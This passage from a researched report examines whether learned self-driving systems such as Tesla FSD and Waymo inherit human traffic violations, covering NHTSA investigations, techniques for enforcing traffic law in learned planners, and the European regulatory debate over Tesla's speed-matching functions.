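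The researchers also found that the car weaved almost every time it approached a particular small bridge. They describe some of its mistakes as surprising because an experienced driver would not make them, so these mistakes cannot be faithful copies of what the demonstrators did.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

The largest official file on traffic violations by a learned driver began on October 7, 2025, when NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD. It covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The main types of violation were:

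| Reported behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering on red, not stopping fully or not staying stopped, or showing the wrong signal colour | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or turning towards lanes for oncoming traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Companies must file the crash reports under a standing NHTSA order. Some complaints describe more than one kind of failure, so the rows overlap. The counts cannot be used to calculate a rate, because they depend on who chose to complain.

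In all six crashes in the first row, the car drove into the junction against a red light, and in at least some of them it had first come to a complete stop. People run only a small share of the red lights they reach, and they don't commonly pull out on red after stopping, so these cases fail the first of the four tests.

Imitation could still be involved through causal confusion. American drivers are usually allowed to turn right on red after stopping, so their recordings contain many cars that stop at a red light and then legally move off. A network that decided when to go by having stopped and detecting a gap in traffic, without taking enough account of its direction of travel, could wrongly drive straight through the red light. The network might also have learned to start when cars in the next lane do, even if only that lane has a green arrow. NHTSA has not published evidence for either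 explanation, but engineers could test both by editing the logged scenes and running the policy on them again.

Some complaints instead allege that the car failed to detect the signal correctly or displayed the wrong colour, which suggests misperception. Several incidents also occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. This suggests a problem with the junction's signals, its layout or the map, because a habit learned from millions of clips should appear at many similar junctions. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there.

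Driving into oncoming lanes is also unlikely to be imitated, because few people turn onto a road past wrong-way signs. Some lane errors may come from route planning. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) describes a 1,000-mile evaluation by AMCI Testing in which FSD often made mistakes in choosing its route and lane. If the system plans a left turn too late, the car may turn from the wrong lane. People also use the wrong lane at intersections, so going straight from a turn-only lane is more likely to be inherited than driving towards oncoming traffic.

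By December 2025, NHTSA's file had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. The agency asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla must state which signals, signs and markings the system perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, whether the map data conflicted with them, and what the car planned to do. The answers could show whether the system detected the red lights.

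Tesla's answers may not show whether the violations were inherited. The agency asked for Tesla's view of the causes and a list of relevant software changes, but none of its eleven numbered questions is specifically about the human driving used for training.

Tesla's answers were originally due on January 19, 2026. In March, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the crash timelines to April 17. The agency has not announced a cause, and in October La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still described the red-light and wrong-lane incidents as under review.

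A separate NHTSA investigation of FSD, into how the system handles sun glare, fog and airborne dust, has gone further. Land Line reports in *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* that the agency has upgraded it to an engineering analysis. That step means NHTSA has found signs of a real safety problem with poor visibility. The finding is not about red lights, and failing to see through glare would be misperception.

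### Waymo and Chinese systems

In December 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Waymo's cars often failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Human drivers often do the same, so this behaviour passes the first test. But the cars may have predicted that he would wait, or Waymo may have set how readily they yield. Fowler's account is not enough to tell whether the cause was one of these or a habit learned from recordings. An experimenter could vary how decisively the pedestrian steps out, which would at least show how much the car's choice depends on its prediction of what the pedestrian will do.

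In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more assertively, and the company presented this as intentional. Waymo could have changed the training data, the rewards or the rules. If the change was intentional, it was a product decision, even if it was modeled on human driving. Waymo also has a separate layer of checks against traffic law, so a violation by the learned planner reaches the road only if it gets past that layer.

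The takeover logs that Ren and colleagues collected are a poor source of evidence on inherited violations in Chinese end-to-end systems, because drivers seldom take over when the car drives the way they do.

### Habits the cars do not share

Learned driving systems do not copy every common human fault. In data from Tesla, cars driving with FSD used their indicators more than Teslas that people drove, and had 83% to 95% fewer episodes of harsh acceleration. A policy that copied Tesla's average customer should show neither difference. Selecting clips of good driving for training could explain both, but a hand-written rule that turns on the indicator before a lane change could also explain the difference in indicator use.

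Johanna.be also found that FSD was cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way before it had to. On Tesla's fixed test routes in six European cities, the car passed 99.7% of its crosswalk tests and 99.9% of its tests of yielding to cyclists. The same system can therefore be considerate towards pedestrians while driving well above the limit on their streets. It could have learned this combination by imitating polite drivers who speed, but it could equally be driving carefully with the wrong speed limit.

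Crash rates are also lower than for human drivers. Fortune (2026) reports that over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Tesla reports that cars using FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla cautions that this comparison does not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, so the difference may reflect people using FSD where driving is easier. A person also supervises FSD and can prevent a crash, so Tesla's figures measure the car and driver together.

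These figures are evidence that a learned driving system need not be as dangerous as the average driver. They are much weaker evidence about inherited violations, because most violations do not end in a crash. When Tesla recalled its rolling-stop function after 15 months in use, the company knew of no related collisions, injuries or deaths.

### How many violations came from imitation

None of these cases meets all four criteria, so no violation can be firmly attributed to imitation from public evidence. The behaviour of FSD version 12 at stop signs comes closest, because of Musk's remark about extra training. Crossing a lane line to go around an obstacle, as Tesla's planner did in Shroff's 2023 demonstration, is another good candidate, since people often do this and the planner had learned from their driving. But nobody outside Tesla has shown that either behaviour would change with the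 share of demonstrators who do the same.

Inherited violations may still be common. The habits most likely to be inherited, such as driving slightly over the limit with the rest of the traffic, seldom cause a crash and are the ones customers are least likely to report. An official file built on complaints and crashes will therefore mostly contain failures that surprise people.

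## How can obedience to traffic law be built into a learned driver?

Besides filtering the demonstrations, engineers can make a learned driver obey traffic law by penalising illegal driving during training, checking each planned path before the car follows it, giving the policy the applicable rules as input, or limiting the car through its settings.

### Penalties during training

Dagda and colleagues, whose cloned policy drove too fast on icy roads and never slowed for pedestrians with priority, trained it further with a reward for obeying parts of the Highway Code. For each recorded image, the method works as follows:

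1. The policy proposes four slightly different combinations of throttle and steering.
2. A simple model of the car's motion predicts its speed and position a moment later for each one.
3. A separate vision-language model lists relevant facts about the scene, such as a wet road or a pedestrian waiting to cross.
4. A logic program uses these facts to decide which of three rules apply: safe speed, safe following distance and giving way. Each candidate scores +1 for a rule it satisfies and −1 for a rule it breaks.
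5. Training makes the candidates with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward for a candidate action a is

R = (1/n) Σ s + 0.05 · (n_pass / n) − ‖a − a*‖²

Here n is the number of rules that apply, s is the score on each, n_pass is the number satisfied, and a* is the expert's action. The last term is the imitation penalty. Suppose one rule applies and it requires the car to slow down, but the expert kept the throttle at 0.3. A candidate that copies the expert gets −1. A candidate that releases the throttle and so satisfies the rule gets 1 + 0.05 − 0.3² = 0.96. The reward is therefore higher for obeying the law, even where the expert broke it.

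The best of three versions raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. Compliance rose from 43.6% to 100% on icy roads and from zero to 100% for giving way, but following distance improved only slightly. Part of the overall gain may come from better copying, since the policy's average throttle error also fell from 47% to 19%. However, Dagda and colleagues retrained the policy leaving out one rule at a time and found that each rule mainly improved the behaviour it covers.

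The policy became more cautious, braking 38.7% of the time on straight stretches, compared with about 30% for the other two versions. The test scored predictions on recorded images, so it does not show whether the car would arrive later or be hit from behind more often. The test also relied on the vision-language model's description of each scene. If that model misses a pedestrian, the give-way rule does not apply and the test records no violation.

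*DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, reports that adding a penalty for running red lights reduced violations from 3.88% to 2.03% in closed-loop driving, but lowered all six of the policy's nuPlan scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points out of 100. These totals do not show whether progress, comfort or collisions got worse. The nuPlan score ignores red lights, so a policy that runs one can gain progress without losing points. Xiaomi trained its main policy with a reward that covers speeding but not red lights.

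### Learning from a rule-based scorer

A policy can also learn to predict how a rule-based program would score a path. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) grouped 700,000 recorded paths to form a fixed set of up to 8,192. Before training, a program that knew the exact positions of all road users simulated every path in the set in every training scene. It gave each path separate scores for collisions, leaving the drivable area and other faults. The network then learned to use camera and laser data to predict both these scores and how closely each path resembled the human's.

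When the network drives, it chooses the path with the lowest penalty, a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of the path's predicted scores. Suppose resemblance to the human has a weight of 0.05 and a traffic rule has a weight of 0.5. An illegal path scores 0.8 for resemblance and 0.1 for the rule, so its penalty is −0.05 ln 0.8 − 0.5 ln 0.1 = 1.16. A legal but unusual path scores 0.1 for resemblance and 0.95 for the rule, so its penalty is 0.14 and the network chooses it. These weights are invented, but they lie within the ranges that Li, Wang and colleagues found to work best, which gave resemblance less weight than safety.

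Learning the scores worked better than applying a handwritten check afterwards. When a handwritten check chose among another planner's paths, using the objects detected by that planner's own sensors, the planner's NAVSIM score rose only from 79.7 to 79.9. A network of the same type that learned the scores reached 82.6.

NAVSIM's original scorer did not check traffic lights. *Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a check that gives a path zero if it crosses a pedestrian crossing on red within the next four seconds, along with checks for driving direction and lane keeping. Its planner reached 91.0 on the original score, which does not show that it ran fewer red lights because that score ignores them. The new check would also miss a red light at a junction without a pedestrian crossing. A network trained this way learns the same gaps, just as GTRS-Dense learned not to penalize violations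 that the human driver had also committed.

### Checking the planned path

Engineers can leave the policy unchanged and check its output for violations. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) names SafetyNet and InterFuser as systems that use handwritten rules to check or constrain a learned planner. If a path breaks a rule, the checker can pick another of the planner's candidates, alter the path or make the car brake. Altering a path can cause new faults. For example, UniAD's final step reduced collisions but sent many more paths over the edge of the road.

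Sometimes no available path satisfies every rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a broken-down vehicle that the car can pass only by leaving its lane. If the checker added up weighted penalties, enough progress and comfort could outweigh a serious offence.

A rulebook avoids this by ranking the rules, so that no amount of success on a lower rule makes up for breaking a higher one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) applies the idea to driving. A rulebook need not put the law first, or even contain all of it. According to *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the rules can come from traffic law, local culture or what customers expect. If a developer ranked "keep up with traffic" above the speed limit, the car would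 break the limit to keep up.

### A stop sign as a formula

A checker needs each rule written in a form that a computer can test, such as temporal logic, which has symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic also measures by how much a path satisfies or breaks a rule.

The British Highway Code, as quoted in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), tells drivers that they must stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap. It does not say how long a stop has to last, so a programmer has to decide. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, require at least one second. If a speed of up to 0.1 metres per second counts as stationary, their rule can take this form:

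F G[0, 1 s] (z ∧ v ≤ 0.1)

Here z means that the car is in the stopping zone before the line, v is its speed in metres per second, and ∧ means "and". G[0, 1 s] means "throughout the next second", and F means "at some moment on this path". The formula requires the car to be stationary in the zone for one full second at some point on the path.

To measure the violation, the checker finds the one-second period in the zone when the car's top speed is lowest, then subtracts that speed from 0.1 metres per second. A path that slows to 5 km/h (1.39 metres per second) and holds that speed scores 0.1 − 1.39 = −1.29, and a negative score means the path breaks the rule.

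Veer and colleagues rank seven rules for junctions. Avoiding collisions comes first, the stop sign is fourth, and a minimum speed of 2 metres per second, which discourages needless stops, is sixth. Their planner turns this order into points. Each rule is worth slightly more than twice the one below it, so the stop-sign rule earns 16.3 points and the three rules below it earn 14.2 together. Leaving aside a small term for the degree of violation, three paths compare as follows:

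| Path | Margin on the stop rule (m/s) | Rules broken | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for two seconds | +0.1 | Minimum speed | 4.0 |
| Slows to 5 km/h | −1.3 | Stop sign, minimum speed | 20.4 |
| Continues at 20 km/h | −5.5 | Stop sign | 16.3 |

The planner correctly ranks a full stop first. But if it finds no path with a full stop, it ranks driving through at 20 km/h above rolling through at 5 km/h, because the slower path also breaks the minimum-speed rule. The ranking in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) would put 5 km/h first, because it starts by comparing how badly each path breaks the most important rule. Under either system, the car should keep moving if stopping would cause a collision with a lorry behind.

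Veer and colleagues' planner produced each plan within 0.14 seconds in six simulated scenarios. That is fast enough to be useful, but the planner was given the other vehicles' future movements, and the tests did not measure whether it reduced violations in ordinary traffic.

Exceptions are harder to write down. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) puts them in the condition of a rule, as in "if the line is solid and nothing blocks the lane, do not cross it". Someone has to think of each exception in advance, and Halder and colleagues think it is often impractical to list every combination of conflicting rules. The ranking may also have to change. *ScenicRules* (2026) notes that an ambulance on duty may rank progress above some road rules and drive against traffic.

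### What happens after an override

A checker can also leave the car in a situation that was rare in its policy's training data. Suppose the recorded drivers nearly always rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, and a checker makes the car stop at one. The policy must then set off from rest, which few of its demonstrations show in that setting. If the policy also has the inertia problem, the car may stay there. The checker must also record that the car has already stopped, or it will force another stop as soon as the car moves.

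The best evidence on overrides comes from *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026), which simulates scenarios around 34 traffic signs on road layouts from Moscow. In many of them, the shortest route to the destination uses a prohibited road. The main measure is the share of runs in which the car obeys the sign and also reaches its destination. Eight standard planners with no explicit access to the rules did both in only 2.9% to 9.0% of runs.

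The researchers then added handwritten overrides to each planner, such as hard braking before a stop line. They ran all eight overridden planners on the training scenarios and kept up to two of the best successful drives from each. Finally, they used these 36,828 drives to retrain PlanT-2, a planner that had learned by imitation, and gave it the signs as an extra input. The retrained version drives without overrides. CaRL, which had learned by trial and error, is included for comparison:

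| Planner | Obeyed and arrived | Same, priority signs | Same, routing signs | Collisions | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT-2 | 5.9% | 5.8% | 1.1% | 43.3% | 208 |
| PlanT-2 with overrides | 67.3% | 82.6% | 38.8% | 28.5% | 156 |
| PlanT-2 retrained | 72.3% | 57.2% | 58.4% | 12.0% | 100 |
| CaRL | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 21.0% | 149 |
| CaRL with overrides | 80.0% | 80.6% | 68.5% | 13.0% | 122 |

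Overrides reduced collisions for all eight planners. The main drawback was a lower efficiency score, which reflects slower driving. But PlanT-2 with overrides still collided more than twice as often as the retrained version. The overrides may have led it into unfamiliar situations that it handled badly, or it may have kept its old tendency to crash. Counting the collisions that happen soon after an override would help distinguish between these explanations.

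Overrides were clearly more successful than retraining for priority signs, which require the car to give way, while retraining was more successful for routing signs, such as no-entry signs. The retrained planner broke the rule in only 3.4% of runs, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign without reaching its destination.

All these planners received perfect information about the signs. On real roads, a checker cannot enforce a stop sign that the car has not detected, and a map can be wrong or out of date. The scenarios also mostly tested one rule at a time, so they provide little evidence about conflicts between rules.

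### Telling the policy which rule applies

A policy cannot reliably obey a sign that is missing from its input. When Smirnova and colleagues hid each sign's type from the retrained planner but left the signs in place as unlabelled objects, its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4% on a sample of 580 runs. The planner had therefore learned to respond to the signs, not just to drive better in general.

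*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds traffic lights, signs and lane layout to the input of six planners and reports gains on four benchmarks. In the *DriveZero* experiments, giving the policy the colour of traffic lights as input raised all six nuPlan scores by between 0.3 and 1.9 points. The red-light penalty did not improve the general driving scores.

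Many traffic rules are not posted on signs, and they differ between places. Smirnova and colleagues found equivalents for 84% to 100% of their 34 signs in each of six other countries, but their comparison does not cover unsigned rules or local exceptions. *MILD* (2026) keeps local rules in a separate store with version numbers, so engineers can update them without retraining the model. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes LLaDA, which uses a language model to adapt driving instructions to a local driver's handbook.

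The difficulty is finding the provisions that apply to a particular scene. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, built a look-up system for Chinese traffic law:

1. They split five legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions under which it applies, using 227 possible tags.
2. The system describes the current scene with the same tags.
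3. It retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of that provision's tags. A rule tagged "motorway" and "roadworks" would not come up at roadworks in a town.
4. A language model turns the retrieved text into lists of what the car must do and must not do.

They compared these lists with human-written ones for 896 combinations of road conditions. The system scored 0.73 for required actions and 0.77 for prohibited ones on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap in wording. The same language model without the look-up scored 0.23 and 0.15, although it did well on questions from the driving-licence exam. Ordinary document search scored at most 0.36 and 0.39.

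A score of 0.73 still leaves many differences from the human lists. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to legal accuracy, since omitting the single word "not" can reverse a rule's meaning. The system also depends on perception. If the car fails to recognise roadworks, the scene lacks that tag and the system doesn't retrieve the relevant provision.

Jian and colleagues also used their system to monitor 20 automated driving systems in a competition on real roads with simulated traffic. Of the 20 systems, 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and more than half failed to give way properly. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these are not rates for ordinary driving. The monitor recorded violations but did not correct them, so the test does not show how much the look-up would improve a car's driving.

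### Settings and company practice

The simplest protection against speeding is a cap that keeps the planned speed at or below the limit. It works regardless of what the policy learned from human drivers, but only if the car has the right limit. In the Brussels test, Tesla's system often displayed 50 km/h in 30 km/h zones, so such a cap would have allowed much of the speeding.

Engineers can also change some planners' driving style without retraining. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes Diffusion Planner, which generates a path in steps while a separate scoring function steers the path towards a chosen speed or level of comfort. They could use this to favour legal speeds, but it would only make violations less likely, not rule them out, and the same control could favour faster driving.

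A setting can also let the customer cap how far the car may exceed the speed limit. Tesla removed such a cap from FSD in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*. The next month, police in Parker stopped a Tesla driver for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed FSD, but the police replied that the person behind the wheel remains legally responsible.

Tesla has used two methods to make its cars stop fully at stop signs. After the 2022 recall, it switched off the rolling-stop function. This left the full stop as the default, because the cars already stopped fully whenever one of that function's conditions was not met. For version 12, Tesla relied on the extra stop-sign training that Musk mentioned, but it has not published how that training worked.

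Waymo's separate legal check lets its engineers change a rule without retraining the planner. It also makes failures easier to trace, because engineers can see in a log whether the planner proposed an illegal path and whether the check accepted it.

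## Should a learned driver break a rule that most people break?

Engineers can make a learned driver keep to the speed limit, but someone has to decide whether it should. Waymo says its system "is designed to follow applicable speed limits" (The Straits Times, 2023). Tesla's European cars can exceed the limit through the two functions that the Brussels testers did not use: Speed Offset, which the driver sets, and Contextual Max Speed, which responds to the car's surroundings, including the speed of other traffic.

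Tesla built both functions deliberately, so neither is an inherited violation. But a developer who trains a car on ordinary driving and never checks whether it obeys the law makes much the same choice by default.

### Reasons to drive as other people do

A car that is much slower than the traffic around it makes other drivers brake or overtake. Tesla treats this as a safety risk but gives no figures for its size. Electrek (2026) gives the owner's view that nobody wants a car doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone while everyone else does 60.

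The car may also have the wrong speed limit. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom, Tesla's contextual setting adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Suppose a car on a motorway reads a 50 km/h sign meant for the exit, while everyone around it is driving at 120. Keeping up with traffic is safer than braking to 50, and probably legal.

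This is the best argument for matching traffic, but it uses other drivers' speeds as evidence of the limit, which works only where most drivers obey it. In the surveys described earlier, the median driver was within the limit on British 30 mph roads and above it on American freeways.

Drivers also sometimes have to bend a rule to get past an obstacle. A Tesla promotional video from Spain, described in DonanımHaber's *Tesla'dan etkileyici manevra*, shows a car entering the opposite lane at roadworks because a worker directs it there. A car that stayed in its lane would block the road. This supports exceptions when obeying the rule is impossible or dangerous, but not for a car doing 60 in a 50 zone, which can slow down.

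Robotaxis sometimes obstruct people. Popular Science reports that a California driver said two Waymos blocked her for nearly 50 minutes, and that as many as five Waymos got in the way of emergency crews at a shooting in Austin. Neither case has been traced to strict obedience to traffic law, and allowing the cars to speed would not have made them move.

### What Tesla's speed study measured

Tesla published its evidence on speeding in September 2026. EU governments had held it since early April, according to ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026). The 708 speeding samples described earlier came from Tesla's engineering fleet, not from customers. In every sample, the traffic-matching function had raised the car's maximum speed, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead or behind.

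Tesla calculated its 98% figure from 680 samples, after excluding 28 taken at low speed. The car was driving faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic in 12 of the 680.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because if there is only one other vehicle, its speed is the median, and a car following it can't stay faster for long without hitting it. The study also doesn't cover empty streets, where there is no traffic to compare with. Nor does it measure how often the car speeds, because Tesla selected only moments when the car was above the detected limit.

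The comparison also ignores the speed limit, so a car doing 64 km/h in a 50 km/h zone passes the test if the traffic is doing 65. Tesla concludes that the function corrects for wrongly detected limits, but to show this it would have to look up the posted limit for each of the 680 samples and count how often the car was within it. In its public summary, as reported by ecomento, Tesla says the system drives at or below the speed of surrounding traffic 98% of the time, but the study supports that figure only for the moments selected for analysis.

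### Reasons to keep to the limit

A small difference in speed can make a large difference to a pedestrian. If a car travels at v metres per second, reacts after t seconds and then brakes at b metres per second squared, it stops after

d = vt + v² / 2b

With a reaction time of one second and braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car at 30 km/h stops in 13.3 metres. The table shows what happens to a pedestrian standing 13.3 metres away if the car is going faster, with the same reaction time and with half of it:

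| Speed | Above a 30 km/h limit | Impact speed, 1 s reaction | Impact speed, 0.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0% | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 33 km/h | 10% | 18 km/h | Stops in time |
| 45 km/h | 50% | 43 km/h | 27 km/h |

At 45 km/h, the slower-reacting car has hardly begun to brake when it reaches the pedestrian. A computer that reacts faster than a person could make up for driving 10% over the limit, but not 50% over. The lowest limits usually apply where people walk and cycle, and Johanna.be found Tesla's system speeding in such places in Brussels.

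The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants regulators to reject both of Tesla's functions. ETSC (2026) argues that Speed Offset breaches UN and EU rules. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* explains that the driver could set an offset of up to 50%. It adds that UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance, forbids systems from letting the driver set a default offset above the determined speed limit. According to ETSC, the Dutch approval did not exempt Tesla from this clause. Tesla's list of five requested exemptions is consistent with that, since the fifth covers matching traffic and none covers an offset chosen by the driver.

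ETSC objects more narrowly to Contextual Max Speed. It accepts that a car may work out the limit from road layout, markings and infrastructure, but not from the speed of other cars. In a statement quoted in Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación*, it says the function lets other drivers' violations justify the car's own, and that approval would give every manufacturer a model for ignoring limits.

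In a letter of April 30, 2026, Sweden's Transport Administration argued that automated systems that systematically exceed speed limits could undermine both the law and the safety benefits people expect from automation. It recommended a vote against Tesla's supervised self-driving system unless Tesla removed the system's ability to speed (TimesLIVE, *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*, 2026).

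Any violation a fleet learns is systematic because all its cars share one policy, whereas human drivers make separate choices. By September, more than 70,000 Tesla drivers in five European countries were using the system for over a million kilometres a day, so any habit it has appears on many streets at once. A fine may change one driver's habits, but one software update can remove a habit from the whole fleet.

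Matching the speed of traffic becomes harder to defend as more cars do it. If most cars on a road match the speed of the cars around them, and the group has drifted above the limit, matching traffic does nothing to bring the group's speed back down.

### Whether the difference in speed is the danger

The belief that slow drivers are as dangerous as fast ones comes largely from David Solomon's 1964 study of main rural roads in the United States. Solomon found that drivers near the average speed had the fewest crashes per mile driven, while both slower and faster drivers had more. This finding appears to support keeping up with traffic.

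However, the speeds of the crashed cars came from accident reports, and many slow vehicles were slow because they were turning or approaching a junction. When later American researchers left out turning vehicles, the extra risk for slow drivers shrank considerably.

Kloeden, McLean and colleagues (1997) reconstructed the speeds of cars in injury crashes on Adelaide city roads with a 60 km/h limit, and compared them with the speeds of other cars passing the same places. The risk of such a crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, and they found no clear increase for drivers below 60.

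Large speed differences can still cause conflicts on fast roads, for instance when a car joins a motorway far below the speed of traffic. But this research gives little support for exceeding a 30 or 50 km/h limit in town to keep up with others. The studies also did not test a car that keeps to the limit and otherwise drives predictably. Their slow drivers were people, who may have driven slowly for reasons that also made them crash.

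A single law-abiding car among speeding ones increases the spread of speeds, but on a road with one lane in each direction it also slows everyone behind it. A columnist in The Straits Times was slowed this way by a robotaxi in San Francisco and found it irritating. Waymo officials suspected that their cars were making people in Phoenix more law-abiding, though there was little research on this in 2023.

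### How people drive behind automated cars

In a study published in *Communications Engineering* in October 2026, Yueying Chu, Peng Liu, Ying Gao and Zhigang Xu found that automated cars have both good and bad effects on how people drive near them. The researchers used existing driving data to compare how people follow automated cars and cars driven by other people. Lott reports for The Epoch Times that people drove more slowly behind automated cars but left a smaller gap. People were also more likely to cut in ahead of an automated car, because it left more room in front.

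The researchers' best explanation for the smaller gap is that automated cars hold a steadier speed, so drivers behind them feel comfortable following more closely. If so, obeying the speed limit does not cause the tailgating, because a car that drove steadily at 10 km/h above the limit would be tailgated too. Obeying the limit does not cause cutting in either, because that depends on the gap the car leaves. The study did not examine overtaking, which is the risk most directly linked to a slow car on a two-lane road.

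If keeping to the speed limit often caused rear-end collisions, Waymo's cars should be rear-ended more often than cars driven by humans. Lott cites a July study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended cars with comparable human drivers on the same roads. This suggests that any harm from keeping to the limit is small enough for Waymo's other habits to outweigh. It does not show that keeping to the limit is harmless, because smoother braking could account for the lower rate.

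### What European regulators have decided

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system on April 10, 2026, after testing it for more than a year and a half. It used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology that does not fit existing rules. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require.

The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, but other countries can recognise it. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania and Slovenia had done so by September, and Italy has since followed. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population.

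Tesla had indicated that vote would take place on October 6. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* reports that the agenda for that day's committee meeting listed only a 25-minute discussion. As of December 5, the vote has not taken place. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives December 15 as a possible date. According to the Dutch road authority, if the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, and so will the national approvals based on it.

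Speeding was one of the main reasons for the delay in EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software. In talks with Germany's transport ministry, Tesla agreed that the system may drive up to 10% above the speed limit, and Germany now supports approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). On December 4, France's transport minister said France would also vote yes, after road tests in August and September and changes that Tesla made at France's request (AutoSpies, *BREAKING! France Flips To Yes*). The two countries have about a third of the EU's population.

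The compromise does not resolve some of the objections. Sweden asked for no speeding function at all, and the UN clause that ETSC cites forbids any offset. The 10% also applies to whatever limit the car uses, even if that limit is wrong, so it would allow 55 km/h in the Brussels 30 km/h zones that the car treated as 50 km/h zones.

It is also unclear what the cap applies to. Stan describes it as a limit on how fast the system may drive, while TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* describes it as a limit on Speed Offset, which could let the car exceed the cap when matching traffic.

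### Who answers for a violation

When a supervised car speeds, the driver is responsible. RDW and Denmark's road authority say so, and Estonia gave this as a reason for approving the system despite its concern about speeding. The Flemish transport ministry told Reuters that the driver "remains 100% responsible", including when the system fails to apply a traffic rule correctly. Police in Parker took the same view of the speeding driver who blamed FSD.

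Fining the driver is simple to enforce, but it penalises the driver for behaviour the company designed. The driver can at least refuse a speed offset above the limit. A car that picks its own speed from the traffic is harder to supervise, especially if it displays the wrong limit.

When police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn, they could not write a ticket because their forms had no place for a car without a driver. California now lets police issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company instead. According to Popular Science, these notices carry no fine for moving violations, but the state counts them when it decides whether a company may keep its permit. Many other places that allow driverless cars still have no clear procedure for moving violations.

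Permits may be a better way to regulate fleets than fines. A fine for one car doing 33 in a 30 zone would mean little to a large company, but a regulator that can suspend the whole fleet has a reason to check whether every car does the same. To act on habitual speeding, the regulator needs the fleet's speed records, because police will notice very few cars going slightly over the limit with the rest of traffic.
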